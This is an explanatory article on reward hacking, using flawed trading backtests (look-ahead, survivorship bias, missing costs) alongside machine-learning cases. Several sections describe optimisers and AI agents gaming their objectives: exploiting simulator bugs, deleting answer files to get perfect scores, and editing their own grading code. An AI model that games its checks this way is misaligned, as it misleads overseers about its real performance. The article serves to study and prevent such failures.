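# Implausibly high scores as a sign of a flawed simulator or objective: reward hacking and the trading backtest

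## What a backtest score measures

Engineers, scientists and investors often test an idea in a simulation before they use it in the world. Many also have a computer try thousands of versions and keep the one with the highest score. If a mistake in the simulation, its data or its scoring code raises scores, this kind of search is likely to find it, and the winning version then owes its score to the mistake. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of around 60 examples, including simulated robots and programs that play computer games. Trading strategies are an unusually clear case because finance has a standard score, the Sharpe ratio, whose normal values are fairly well known.

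The Sharpe ratio measures how much a strategy earns for the risk it takes. A fund that tracks the American stock market usually scores between 0.4 and 1. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) describes a strategy that scored 35 because Gencay had deliberately fed it the next day's returns. An owner who saw only the score would have to decide whether the strategy was extraordinarily good or the test was flawed. To decide, the owner would need to know how the score is produced and how far chance alone can move it.

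### From market data to daily returns

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. The program moves through the data one day at a time. At the close of day t, it collects information an investor could have known by then, such as prices and trading volumes through that day. From this it computes a signal, a number the strategy uses to decide what to hold. A rule turns the signal into a position, the share of the portfolio held in each asset. The strategy holds this position from day t+1, and the program calculates what it earned from that day's price moves. Gencay's program applies the one-day delay to every strategy, because without it a strategy could profit from price moves that had already happened.

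Devanathan, Tzikas and Boyd (2026), in *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios*, test one rule simple enough to follow by hand. It starts from a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. On the last trading day of each month, the rule estimates the portfolio's volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) from the previous 11 trading days. If the estimate is above a target of 7% a year, the rule moves money into cash until the expected volatility is back at 7%. If the estimate is 14%, for example, the portfolio becomes 30% stocks, 20% bonds and 50% cash. The volatility estimate is the signal, and the 30/20/50 split is the position.

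The program also has to subtract the cost of trading. Buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, and the difference is called the spread. Devanathan and colleagues assume a spread of 5 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent) and charge half of it on whatever the strategy buys or sells. Selling half the portfolio, as in the example, therefore costs 0.0125% of its value. Gencay charges a commission of 1 basis point, a spread of 2 basis points, a yearly fee of 50 basis points for borrowing shares to bet on their fall, and an allowance for market impact, which is the amount by which a large order moves the price against the trader.

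For a strategy that holds a single asset, and leaving aside interest on cash and market impact, the whole calculation for one day fits on a line:

net return on day t+1 = w(t) × R(t+1) − c × |w(t) − w(t−1)|

Here w(t) is the share of the portfolio that the strategy puts into the asset after the close of day t, R(t+1) is the asset's return on the next day, and c is the cost of trading one unit. A five-year backtest produces about 1,260 daily returns.

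### The Sharpe ratio

The score condenses those returns into one number. The economist William Sharpe, after whom the ratio takes its name, lists the paper that sets it out on his page *Articles and Papers*, with the description "return per unit of risk". In its annual form it is

Sharpe ratio = (mean daily return − daily risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of daily excess returns × √252

where the risk-free rate is what an investor could have earned without taking risk, an excess return is a return minus that rate, and 252 is the usual number of trading days in a year. Take a strategy that earns 0.04% on an average day with a standard deviation of 1%, and treat the risk-free rate as zero. Its daily ratio is 0.04. Multiplying by √252, or about 15.9, gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.63.

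The square root arises because daily fluctuations partly cancel, while average gains add up in full. Over 252 days the average gains sum to about 10%, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √252, to about 15.9%, and 10 divided by 15.9 is again 0.63. This scaling holds only if one day's return has no correlation with the next. When gains tend to follow gains, a year's swings are wider than the rule implies and the annual figure comes out too high. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) showed that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 to get an annual one is not valid in general.

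Investors like the ratio partly because betting more does not raise it. Doubling every position with borrowed money doubles both the mean excess return and the standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same if borrowing costs no more than the risk-free rate. The definition varies slightly between authors. Devanathan and colleagues use compound growth instead of the simple average, which gives their 60/40 portfolio a ratio of 0.56 rather than the conventional 0.60. A difference this small does not matter when the ratio being judged is 35.

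### Ordinary values

Gencay reports the ratio for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, as do Devanathan and colleagues. Firms that trade very fast are at the upper end of the scale. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) used confidential records from the Swedish financial regulator to follow 16 such firms' trading in 25 large Swedish stocks.

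| What traded | Period | Sharpe ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 2007–2016 | 0.42 | Gencay |
| S&P 500 fund | 2017–2021 | 0.98 | Gencay |
| S&P 500 fund | 2022–2025 | 0.67 | Gencay |
| S&P 500 fund | 2006–2025 | 0.46 | Devanathan and colleagues |
| 60% stocks, 40% bonds | 2006–2025 | 0.56 | Devanathan and colleagues |
| Best portfolio in the same paper | 2006–2025 | 1.08 | Devanathan and colleagues |
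| Median high-frequency firm | 2010–2014 | 1.61 | Baron and colleagues |
| High-frequency firm at the 90th percentile | 2010–2014 | 11.1 | Baron and colleagues |

The figures for high-frequency firms leave out trading fees, though Baron and colleagues estimated the exchange fees and found that they made little difference. These firms make many small trades, so much of their good and bad luck cancels within a single day. A strategy that changes its holdings once a day or once a month lacks this advantage. In *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, Pav (2026) expects the true annual Sharpe ratio of strategies measured on daily returns to be not much higher than about 2.5.

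If daily returns follow a normal distribution, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.63 loses money on about 48% of days and in roughly one year out of four. With a ratio of 11.1, it loses on about 24% of days, and with a ratio of 35, on three or four days a year. At a ratio of 35 and a daily standard deviation of 1%, it earns about 2.2% on an average day.

### How far chance can move the score

A backtest's Sharpe ratio is an estimate of the strategy's true ratio, which is the value an endlessly long record would give under unchanged conditions. With only a few years of returns, the estimate is noisy. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list neglect of sample size as one of five major problems in how people interpret the ratio.

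The usual measure of this noise is the t-statistic, which is the mean return divided by its own standard error. By convention a value of about 2 counts as reasonable evidence that the true mean is above zero, because a strategy with no edge at all would get that far by luck only about once in forty times. With n daily returns the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √n. The t-statistic is therefore the daily Sharpe ratio times √n, and since n is 252 times the number of years, it follows that

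t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy with a true annualized Sharpe ratio of 0.6 has an expected t-statistic of 1.2 after four years, 1.8 after nine, and 2 after about eleven. Gencay set aside a nine-year test period in some experiments because nine years is just long enough to confirm a ratio of about 0.7.

By the same arithmetic, the standard error of an ordinary annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. Backtests commonly cover between one and ten years, according to Pav, so the standard error ranges from about 1.0 for one year to about 0.3 for ten, which is large for a ratio that is usually below 1. The 60/40 portfolio of Devanathan and colleagues scored 0.13, 0.99, 0.87 and 0.48 in four successive five-year periods. All four scores lie within one five-year standard error (0.45) of the 0.56 for the full twenty years, so an unchanging true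 ratio could easily have produced them.

A starker example comes from Gencay's experiments, which included a baseline strategy that chose its holdings at random. It scored −0.57 over the ten years to 2016 and 0.55 over the next nine, when it made a profit of 23%. Someone who saw only the second period might have taken it for a sound, if modest, strategy.

None of this helps evaluate the strategy that scored 35. Over five years, a ratio of 35 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 78, which luck in a single backtest can't plausibly explain. More data would not show whether the returns are right either. The t-statistic only measures how far the average computed return is from zero relative to the scatter of the returns, and using it assumes that the program computed them correctly.

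### Searching for a high score

Few people backtest only one strategy. In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) built a small demonstration program around a rule that buys or sells a stock on a fixed day of each month. The program tries all 22 possible trading days, both directions of bet, and every permitted combination of holding period and maximum loss. With its standard settings, it tests 55,000 variants and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio.

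Such a program is an optimiser, meaning any process that tries many candidates and keeps those that score highest. An optimiser can also use a large language model, as in Gencay's main experiment, where one proposed a hundred strategies, each under a hint such as momentum or low volatility. Human researchers also act as optimisers, on a smaller scale. Devanathan and two colleagues chose their 11-day window for estimating volatility "after a modest search over various values".

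The objective is the number that the optimiser is designed to raise, as the code computes it. An investor wants future profit at a tolerable risk, but nobody can compute that in advance, and the optimiser receives only the Sharpe ratio that the program computes. If the programmer forgot to subtract trading costs, the objective is a Sharpe ratio before trading costs, even if the documentation describes it as after costs. The simulator is the program that stands in for the real world while the optimiser scores its candidates. A backtester simulates a market, just as a physics engine can simulate the floor on which a robot will walk.

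Because a search can fit chance patterns in one period of history, careful researchers split their data by time. They search for and choose a strategy using the earlier part, called the design window, and hold back a later part, called the evaluation window, to test it. Bailey and colleagues use the older terms "in sample" and "out of sample". Gencay's language model used only results from 2017 to 2021 and had no access to those from 2022 to 2025 until the search was over.

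Reward hacking occurs when a candidate gets a high score through behaviour that, in the words of Krakovna and colleagues, "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. The definition does not require an intention to cheat. Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the task specification, in which they include the simulated environment as well as the scoring formula, and consider the learning algorithm to have done its job. They add that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the specification, where a weaker one would have missed it and come closer to the intended outcome.

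## Four ways a score can rise without a better result

Krakovna and colleagues group mistakes in the scoring formula with mistakes in the simulator, but the two need different corrections. A score can also be high because a candidate gained access to the scoring code or its data. Even when the test is sound, the best of many noisy results may be high only by luck.

| Cause | What is wrong | Repair | Same score on fresh data from the same simulator? | Same score in the real world? |
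|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The formula rewards something other than the aim | Change the formula | Yes | Yes |
| Simulator error | The program computes events that would not happen | Correct the simulator | Yes, if the new data set off the same error | No |
| Exposed scoring | The candidate can read or alter the scoring code or its inputs | Put them out of the candidate's reach | Usually | Only if the real system has the same opening |
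| Selection luck | Nothing | Test again on new data, or discount the score for the number of attempts | No | No |

Fresh data from the same simulator means a new random start in a game, or a backtest run with the same code on a period of prices that the search did not use. The last column shows what the same formula would give when applied to the candidate's behaviour in the real world. Researchers check fresh data whenever they hold back an evaluation window, but this check reliably catches only selection luck. A strategy that profits from a flaw in the backtester will usually profit from it in the evaluation window too.

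### Wrong objective

In CoastRunners, a computer game about boat racing, players earn points by hitting targets along the course but are not directly rewarded for getting around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to raise this score. It found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

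No part of the game malfunctioned, and the boat could earn those points again in every new race. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, but on this course it didn't. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the program would have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had had no lagoon. A designer therefore can't judge a scoring formula without also looking at the environment where the program earns its points.

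Krakovna and colleagues classify the target points as reward shaping, which means rewarding a learner for steps towards a goal. Shaping can change which behaviour scores best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that each reward equals the change in some measure of progress. A boat that circles back to its starting point would then gain nothing from the lap.

The flipped Lego block also came from an attempt at shaping. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one brick on another. When they rewarded only finished stacks, the arm never learned the full task from its ordinary starting position, so they added smaller rewards, such as 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, compared with 1 for a finished stack. At one stage, the code measured the lift from the wrong point on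 the brick, so the arm could earn the lifting reward by turning the brick over. In another failure, the arm never stacked the brick because it would have stopped earning the lifting reward before the stacking reward began.

More accurate physics would not have helped, because a real arm could also flip a real block. The goal needed a fuller description. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

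A repaired formula may have its own loophole. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary search, in which a program randomly changes candidates and breeds from the best. They call wrong objectives "misspecified fitness functions", because the field calls an objective a fitness function. In one anecdote, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. The search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and toppled over head first. This swung the foot high into the air, and the creature scored nearly ten times as well as the earlier ones without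 jumping.

### Simulator error

Lehman and colleagues put searches that exploit bugs in simulations or hardware in a separate category, "unintended debugging". In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to write software for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. Because the formula rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot, a force of zero earned a perfect score. The formula was reasonable and would have given the same programs a terrible score in a real landing.

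Other creatures gained speed from small errors that added up. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated animals made of connected blocks, at first used Euler's method to compute their movements. The method advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The resulting error is small for slow movements and grows quickly for fast ones. For a weight on a spring, the simplest version of the method multiplies the energy at every step by

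1 + (ωΔ)²

where ω is the angular rate of the oscillation and Δ is the length of the step. A movement ten times as fast therefore gains a hundred times as large a share of false energy per step. Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at speeds that no real animal of that build could reach.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues used a soft-robot simulator that took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, to save computation. Their search produced creatures of only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator then applied a force to push them out, which gave them extra energy and let them vibrate across the floor. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

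Sometimes the simulator is a neural network trained to imitate a game. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a player inside an imitation of the shooting game Doom, where the score was how long it survived while monsters threw fireballs. In one setting of the imitation, players scored a perfect 2,100 most of the time, then did worse than random play in the real game. An earlier paper from the same project, *World Models* (2018), describes a partial remedy that doesn't require finding the error. Adding randomness to the imitation made its flaws harder to exploit, and players that did well in the noisier version generally did better in the normal one.

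### Exposed scoring

Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolutionary search for repairs to faulty programs. The objective compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, which caused the scoring code to give full marks to that program and all its peers. Most of the programs with perfect scores had therefore done nothing unusual, and inspecting one of those would not have revealed the cause.

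Lehman and colleagues count this as a misspecified fitness function. It has its own heading here because a better formula is not a lasting fix. The researchers could have given no marks when a file was missing, but a program that can delete a file can often also overwrite it with its own output. Keeping the answers where candidates have no access is safer. In another of their cases, by contrast, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and the search found a program that always returned an empty list. That program never touched the scoring code, and a test that the output contained all the original numbers would have stopped it.

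Krakovna and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" for interference with the objective itself, and point out that any objective has to exist physically somewhere, on a computer or in a person's head. For example, an AI agent might edit the code that grades it. A candidate may also raise its score just by reading the data used to grade it. A backtest needs the return on day t+1 to score a decision made on day t, and a strategy whose code can open the same price table can look up that return.

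How the candidate got the score determines whether it would recur. A program that deletes the answers will get the same score every time it runs, but one that copied a particular set of answers will fail when those answers change.

### Selection luck

The best score can mislead even when every part of the test works. If someone tries 55,000 variants of a trading rule, as Bailey and colleagues' program does, some will look good on a few years of noisy returns even if none has any real advantage. On new data, the best variant's score tends to fall towards its true value. The remedy is more data or a correction for the number of attempts. One new sample may not be enough to show whether a rule has a real advantage, since Gencay's random strategy made a profit over nine years.

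*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) summarises an older classification that makes a similar distinction. "Regressional inaccuracy" is error that comes from noise in the measure and grows with stronger optimisation. "Extremal model insufficiency" occurs when a model leaves out factors that become dominant once optimisation has pushed the system to an extreme. Feldt's simulator is close to the second kind, because it worked at ordinary forces but failed at the enormous ones the search had reached.

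### Cases that fit more than one heading

A backtest that omits trading costs can count as a wrong objective or as a simulator error, depending on what its owner takes it to compute. If the owner takes it to compute returns before costs, the computation is correct and a real account would show the same returns before costs, but the owner asked for the wrong number. If the owner takes it to simulate an account, the simulator is wrong because the simulated balance grows in a way that no real balance would. In both cases, the missing term is c × |w(t) − w(t−1)|, and the same line of code adds it. The label matters little here because the inflated score will recur in the evaluation window under either description.

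Market impact is less ambiguous. A backtest that ignores it simulates a market that behaves differently from the real one, so a real account would earn less than the backtest shows, even before commissions.

Dharna and colleagues classify their examples by how researchers fixed them, and they call the line between categories fuzzy. In one example, researchers trained programs to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, and the rewards rose as hoped. But the programs had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in player then took over and fought competently. Because the researchers fixed this by changing the area's boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in, Dharna and colleagues classify it as a weakness of the environment. If the researchers had instead penalised the programs for leaving, it would have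 counted as a flaw in the reward.

Asking what would happen in the real world can distinguish a flawed objective from a simulator error when the two look alike. Lehman and colleagues give two design problems as examples of objectives that lacked an expert's unstated knowledge. In one, a search for optical systems found a design twice as good as earlier ones, with a lens more than 20 metres thick. The objective had no limit on size, and nothing suggests that the optics were wrong. In the other, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms used a model of the forces between them that physicists had supplied. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which is physically impossible, so this was a simulator error. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law.

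An accidental pattern can look like selection luck but recur in new data. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. High-scoring networks ignored most of what they sensed. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its last result. The program that generated the data produced this pattern every time, whereas a pattern that arose by chance in one set of data would have vanished in the next. The trick stopped working when the researchers put the objects in random order.

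Look-ahead, the use of information that was not available when a decision was made, can also fall under two headings. It is a simulator error if the backtester gives every strategy tomorrow's prices, and it is exposed scoring if one strategy's code fetches them from a table it should not be able to open.

### What theory shows about imperfect objectives

The examples leave open how good an objective has to be before a search can safely raise it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the question precise. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, and two reward functions, which can stand for the true aim and a proxy, the substitute that the optimiser actually receives. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under the first function, and J₂(π) for its total under the second.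 The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, a change of policy can raise one total while lowering the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. This proxy misses some improvements, but it never ranks a worse choice above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

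The main theorem applies when the robot may also choose at random, with any probabilities. Over all such stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Once random choices are allowed, the first proxy for the cleaning robot ranks a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning the attic half the time, and nothing else, scores an average of 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every time scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1.

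The general proof relies on the fact that the average total is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) × F(s,a)

where R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s,a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. By adjusting its probabilities, a policy can shift these frequencies slightly in any feasible direction. Unless the two reward functions agree about every direction, some small shift raises one total and lowers the other.

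This standard is strict because even a tiny reversal makes a proxy hackable, but Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They show that, under mild conditions, a finite list of policies, such as 55,000 fixed trading rules, always has an unhackable proxy that is informative and differs from the true ranking. An investor's own proxy may still be hackable. The theorem also assumes that the proxy and the true score are both average sums of rewards. Profit before and after costs can fit that description, but a Sharpe ratio can't, because it divides a mean by a standard deviation.

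Skalse and colleagues' theorem compares two reward functions in one environment, so it does not cover Feldt's braking programs, which had a sensible reward and a wrong environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) holds the reward fixed and compares two sets of dynamics, one for the simulator and one for reality. The earlier proof does not carry over, because the average total reward is not a weighted sum of the probabilities that govern what happens next. A different proof, which compares how the two totals change as the policy changes, reaches the same conclusion. If policies may randomise freely, a simulator with wrong dynamics will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks all of them correctly or one of the two environments makes every policy equally good. For finite lists of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy are not enough to make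 a simulator safe.

The paper also gives a limit on how large such a reversal can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most δ, and the policy looks about H steps ahead. Then a policy that beats another by more than about δH² in the simulator cannot lose to it by more than that amount in reality. If δ is 0.001, the limit is 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10 for a horizon of 10 steps (1%), and 10 out of a possible 100 for a horizon of 100 steps (10%). The same small error in each step can thus do much more harm over a long simulation.

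### Whether simulator bugs matter in reality

A deployed system has no simulator bugs to exploit, so simulator errors may seem to be only a nuisance for researchers. Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection after describing a simulated robot that learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead of walking. The objection is partly right. A real aircraft will not stop gently because a number overflowed, and an engineer who tries the software on a safe test rig first will lose only time.

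A bug in a backtest, though, costs the investor money because the real market doesn't have it. They chose the strategy for profits that existed only in the simulator, and will pay real trading costs to pursue them.

Krakovna and colleagues reply more broadly that the underlying fault is a false assumption that the system can exploit, and that a simulator bug is one instance. Designers of real systems also make such assumptions, often without noticing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system for directing traffic, whose designers might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. A capable enough optimiser could find one and use it.

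Experiments on physical hardware support the reply. Dharna and colleagues recount how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolutionary search to configure a real circuit, with no simulator involved. They wanted an oscillator with a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, and they left out the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the frequency. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but on an oscilloscope its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Those waves happened to be steady enough to score well over the 2 milliseconds that the scoring code sampled. The test relied on the unstated assumption that any signal would come from the circuit itself.

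## How look-ahead and unrealistic trading assumptions raise a Sharpe ratio

A single wrong index in a backtester's code can let a strategy trade on the very return it is about to earn. The rule in this example buys an asset after a day on which its price rose, and bets on a fall after a day on which it fell:

```
for each trading day t:
    ret[t]      = close[t] / close[t-1] - 1
    position[t] = +1 if ret[t] > 0 else -1
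    profit[t]   = position[t-1] * ret[t]    # correct
    profit[t]   = position[t]   * ret[t]    # wrong: one day early
```

The program should contain only one of the last two lines. The correct one applies the position chosen after yesterday's close to today's return. The wrong one runs without an error message, but it applies the position chosen after today's close to today's return, which is already known by then. Because the position is the sign of that same return, the profit is the return's absolute value, and the strategy never has a losing day.

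### What it is worth to know the direction

Suppose the asset's daily return R follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so that no honest rule can make money on average. Leave out trading costs and the risk-free rate. A strategy that always knows the sign of the next return earns |R| every day. The mean of |R| is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The mean of its square is σ², so its variance is σ²(1 − 2/π). Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

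daily Sharpe ratio = √(2/π) ÷ √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 1.32

and multiplying by √252 gives about 21 a year. The volatility cancels out, so the figure is the same for a calm bond fund and a wild small stock. A strategy that also knew the size of each move could score higher still, by betting less on the large ones and so evening out its profits.

Most leaks reveal less than this. Let the strategy guess the sign correctly with probability p, whatever the size of the move, and write a = 2p − 1. It now earns |R| on some days and loses |R| on others. The mean falls to aσ√(2/π), while the mean square stays at σ², so

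daily Sharpe ratio = a√(2/π) ÷ √(1 − 2a²/π)

| Share of days guessed correctly | Mean daily profit if σ is 1% | Annual Sharpe ratio | Annual ratio if the guesses are better on large moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.05% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 55% | 0.08% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 0.16% | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0.80% | 21 | 21 |

The last column accounts for a real forecast's tendency to be right more often when the move is large. For a forecast and a return that are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation r, *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026) gives the probability that the forecast has the right sign as ½ + arcsin(r)/π. The same Sharpe ratio formula then applies, with r in place of a.

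A leak that raises the share of correct guesses from 50% to 53% thus produces a ratio of about 0.8, which is ordinary for an index fund, so nobody would investigate it. The misaligned line of code can have the same effect. Suppose the rule buys when the price is above its level of L days ago, and the program again credits it with the return of the day just ended. On random prices, the correlation between the L-day change and the last day's change is 1/√L. With L = 1, the rule has the perfect foresight of the example, and its score of 21 looks impossible. The same bug produces scores that look possible when the trend is longer: 2.9 with a 20-day trend, which gets the sign right 57% of the time, and 0.8 with a 252-day trend, which gets it right 52% of the time.

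Holding many assets magnifies the effect. If a strategy splits its money equally over N assets with independent profits, the average profit is unchanged but its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √N, so the Sharpe ratio grows by √N. Guessing 53% of signs correctly on 100 such assets gives a Sharpe ratio of 7.6, compared with 0.8 on one asset. Gencay's strategy scored 35 when deliberately given the next day's returns, which is what the formula gives for perfect foresight on about three independent assets. Real profits are rarely independent. If every pair has correlation ρ, the factor becomes √(N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)), which is about 3 instead of 10 for 100 assets with ρ = 0.1.

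### Averages and company lists taken from the future

A program can look ahead even when it matches every position with the right return, for example by computing an average over the whole data set and using it on every simulated day. A rule might buy whenever the price is below its full-period average and bet on a fall whenever it is above. A rise tomorrow lifts every later price and therefore the average, so a price below the average is more likely to be followed by rises. On random prices, this rule has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.05 divided by the square root of the number of years, or 0.47 for five years. If the rule used an average of past prices only, the expected ratio would be zero.

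Cleaning the data can also introduce look-ahead. Researchers often cap extreme returns at some percentile so that recording errors do not dominate a result. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) examines studies of corporate bonds in which the percentile comes from the full sample, including future months, so an investor could not have known the cap at the time. Other filters have already dealt with the recording errors, so the cap removes real losses and gains that an investor would have had.

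The list of assets may also rely on information from after the test period began. Testing a strategy on the companies now in an index leaves out those that went bankrupt or shrank too much to stay in it. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) measures this effect on India's NIFTY Smallcap 250. Of the 1,437 stocks that had been in the index during the nine-year test, 1,185 were missing from the current list. The current members returned 26.17% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.160, compared with 21.23% and 1.063 for the complete set. The error raises the annual return by nearly five percentage points but the Sharpe ratio by only about 0.1, partly because the current list also omits companies that grew too large for a small-company index.

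The bias tends to grow the further back the test goes. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested trading agents, which are programs that use a large language model to decide what to buy and sell, on a fixed list of 56 large American companies. An equal investment in each of today's 56 companies returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 fund. In 2026, when the list was nearly up to date, the same investment returned 11.4%, compared with 12.1% for the fund. Even the stocks that the agents sold beat the fund by 0.94% over the next 20 trading days, so almost any choice from this list would have looked good against the index.

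Rules for selecting stocks can also introduce look-ahead. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that FinCon, a published trading agent, chose from stocks with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied that rule at the start of the test, because it counts articles that had not yet been published. The effect on FinCon's returns is unknown.

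### Prices no one could get

Many backtests match news to prices by date and ignore the time of publication. A headline that appears at 16:05 in New York is then paired with that day's 16:00 closing price. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a stock for a day after good earnings news or a raised outlook, and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade on 2026 data when headlines were matched by date and trades ran from close to close. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when each headline was available only after its publication time and trades were made from the next opening price. The whole difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close, which earned 103.0 basis points per trade in the first version and lost 8.3 in the second.

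This profit depends on trading at a price set before the news came out, as well as on seeing the news early. In another experiment, Wang gave language-model agents the evening's headlines before they decided, but still filled their orders at the next morning's opening price. Their returns did not improve, because the market had already reacted by the open. Over five days, the agents' decisions about stocks with evening news gained 0.53% measured from the previous close and 0.00% measured from the open, though even the 0.53% gain could have been due to chance.

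A close-to-close test can be unrealistic even without a late headline. A strategy that needs the closing price to compute its signal normally cannot buy at that price, because the market has closed. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) studied how much such assumptions matter. Twelve strategies, five using signals from language models and seven using standard rules, traded the same computer-generated prices under six sets of assumptions. The most generous set filled every order immediately and in full, close to the closing price. The default set delayed orders by one time step, limited each to 5% of the trading volume, and charged more for large orders and for trades at volatile moments. The other four lengthened the delay, widened the spread or tightened the volume limit, separately or together. Each strategy made 12 decisions per run, and Xue tested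 every combination of strategy and assumptions on ten price paths in each of three kinds of market. Including extra runs to measure the randomness of the language models, there were 2,462 runs.

Xue compared the strategies' rankings under different assumptions using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between the generous and default assumptions, τ was 0.82 in a calm market but only 0.21 in a volatile one. Twelve strategies form 66 pairs, so about 6 pairs swapped order in the calm market and about 26 in the volatile one. In the volatile market, switching from the generous to the default assumptions moved the first-ranked strategy down to sixth and the ninth-ranked up to second.

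The evidence is limited because the prices were artificial and the 95% intervals for the two figures, 0.48 to 0.94 and 0.00 to 0.52, overlap slightly. The low agreement also came from a test with only two assets. With ten assets and a slightly smaller set of strategies, τ was 0.85. Much of the change in rankings came from computing a standard deviation from 12 returns, since rankings by total return agreed much better (0.70 in the volatile market).

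More realistic fills did not lower every score; the strategy that rose from ninth to second improved its Sharpe ratio from 8.19 to 9.51. Xue notes that this may not reflect better decisions, because frequent trading was costly in so short a test and the default assumptions suppressed some of it. Even a strategy that chose its holdings at random scored 9.35 under the generous assumptions. An annualised ratio from so short a test cannot be compared with typical ratios from years of trading.

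### Missing costs

Trading costs can cancel a small advantage, as the sign-guessing strategy shows. If its guesses are as likely to point up as down, it reverses its whole position every other day on average. Each reversal trades twice the value of the portfolio, so the strategy trades the full value once a day on average. At 5 basis points per unit traded, the lowest charge in Wang's benchmark, it pays 0.05% a day. For an asset with a daily volatility of 1%, that is slightly more than the strategy earns by being right 53% of the time. Leaving out the cost therefore raises its Sharpe ratio from about zero to 0.8.

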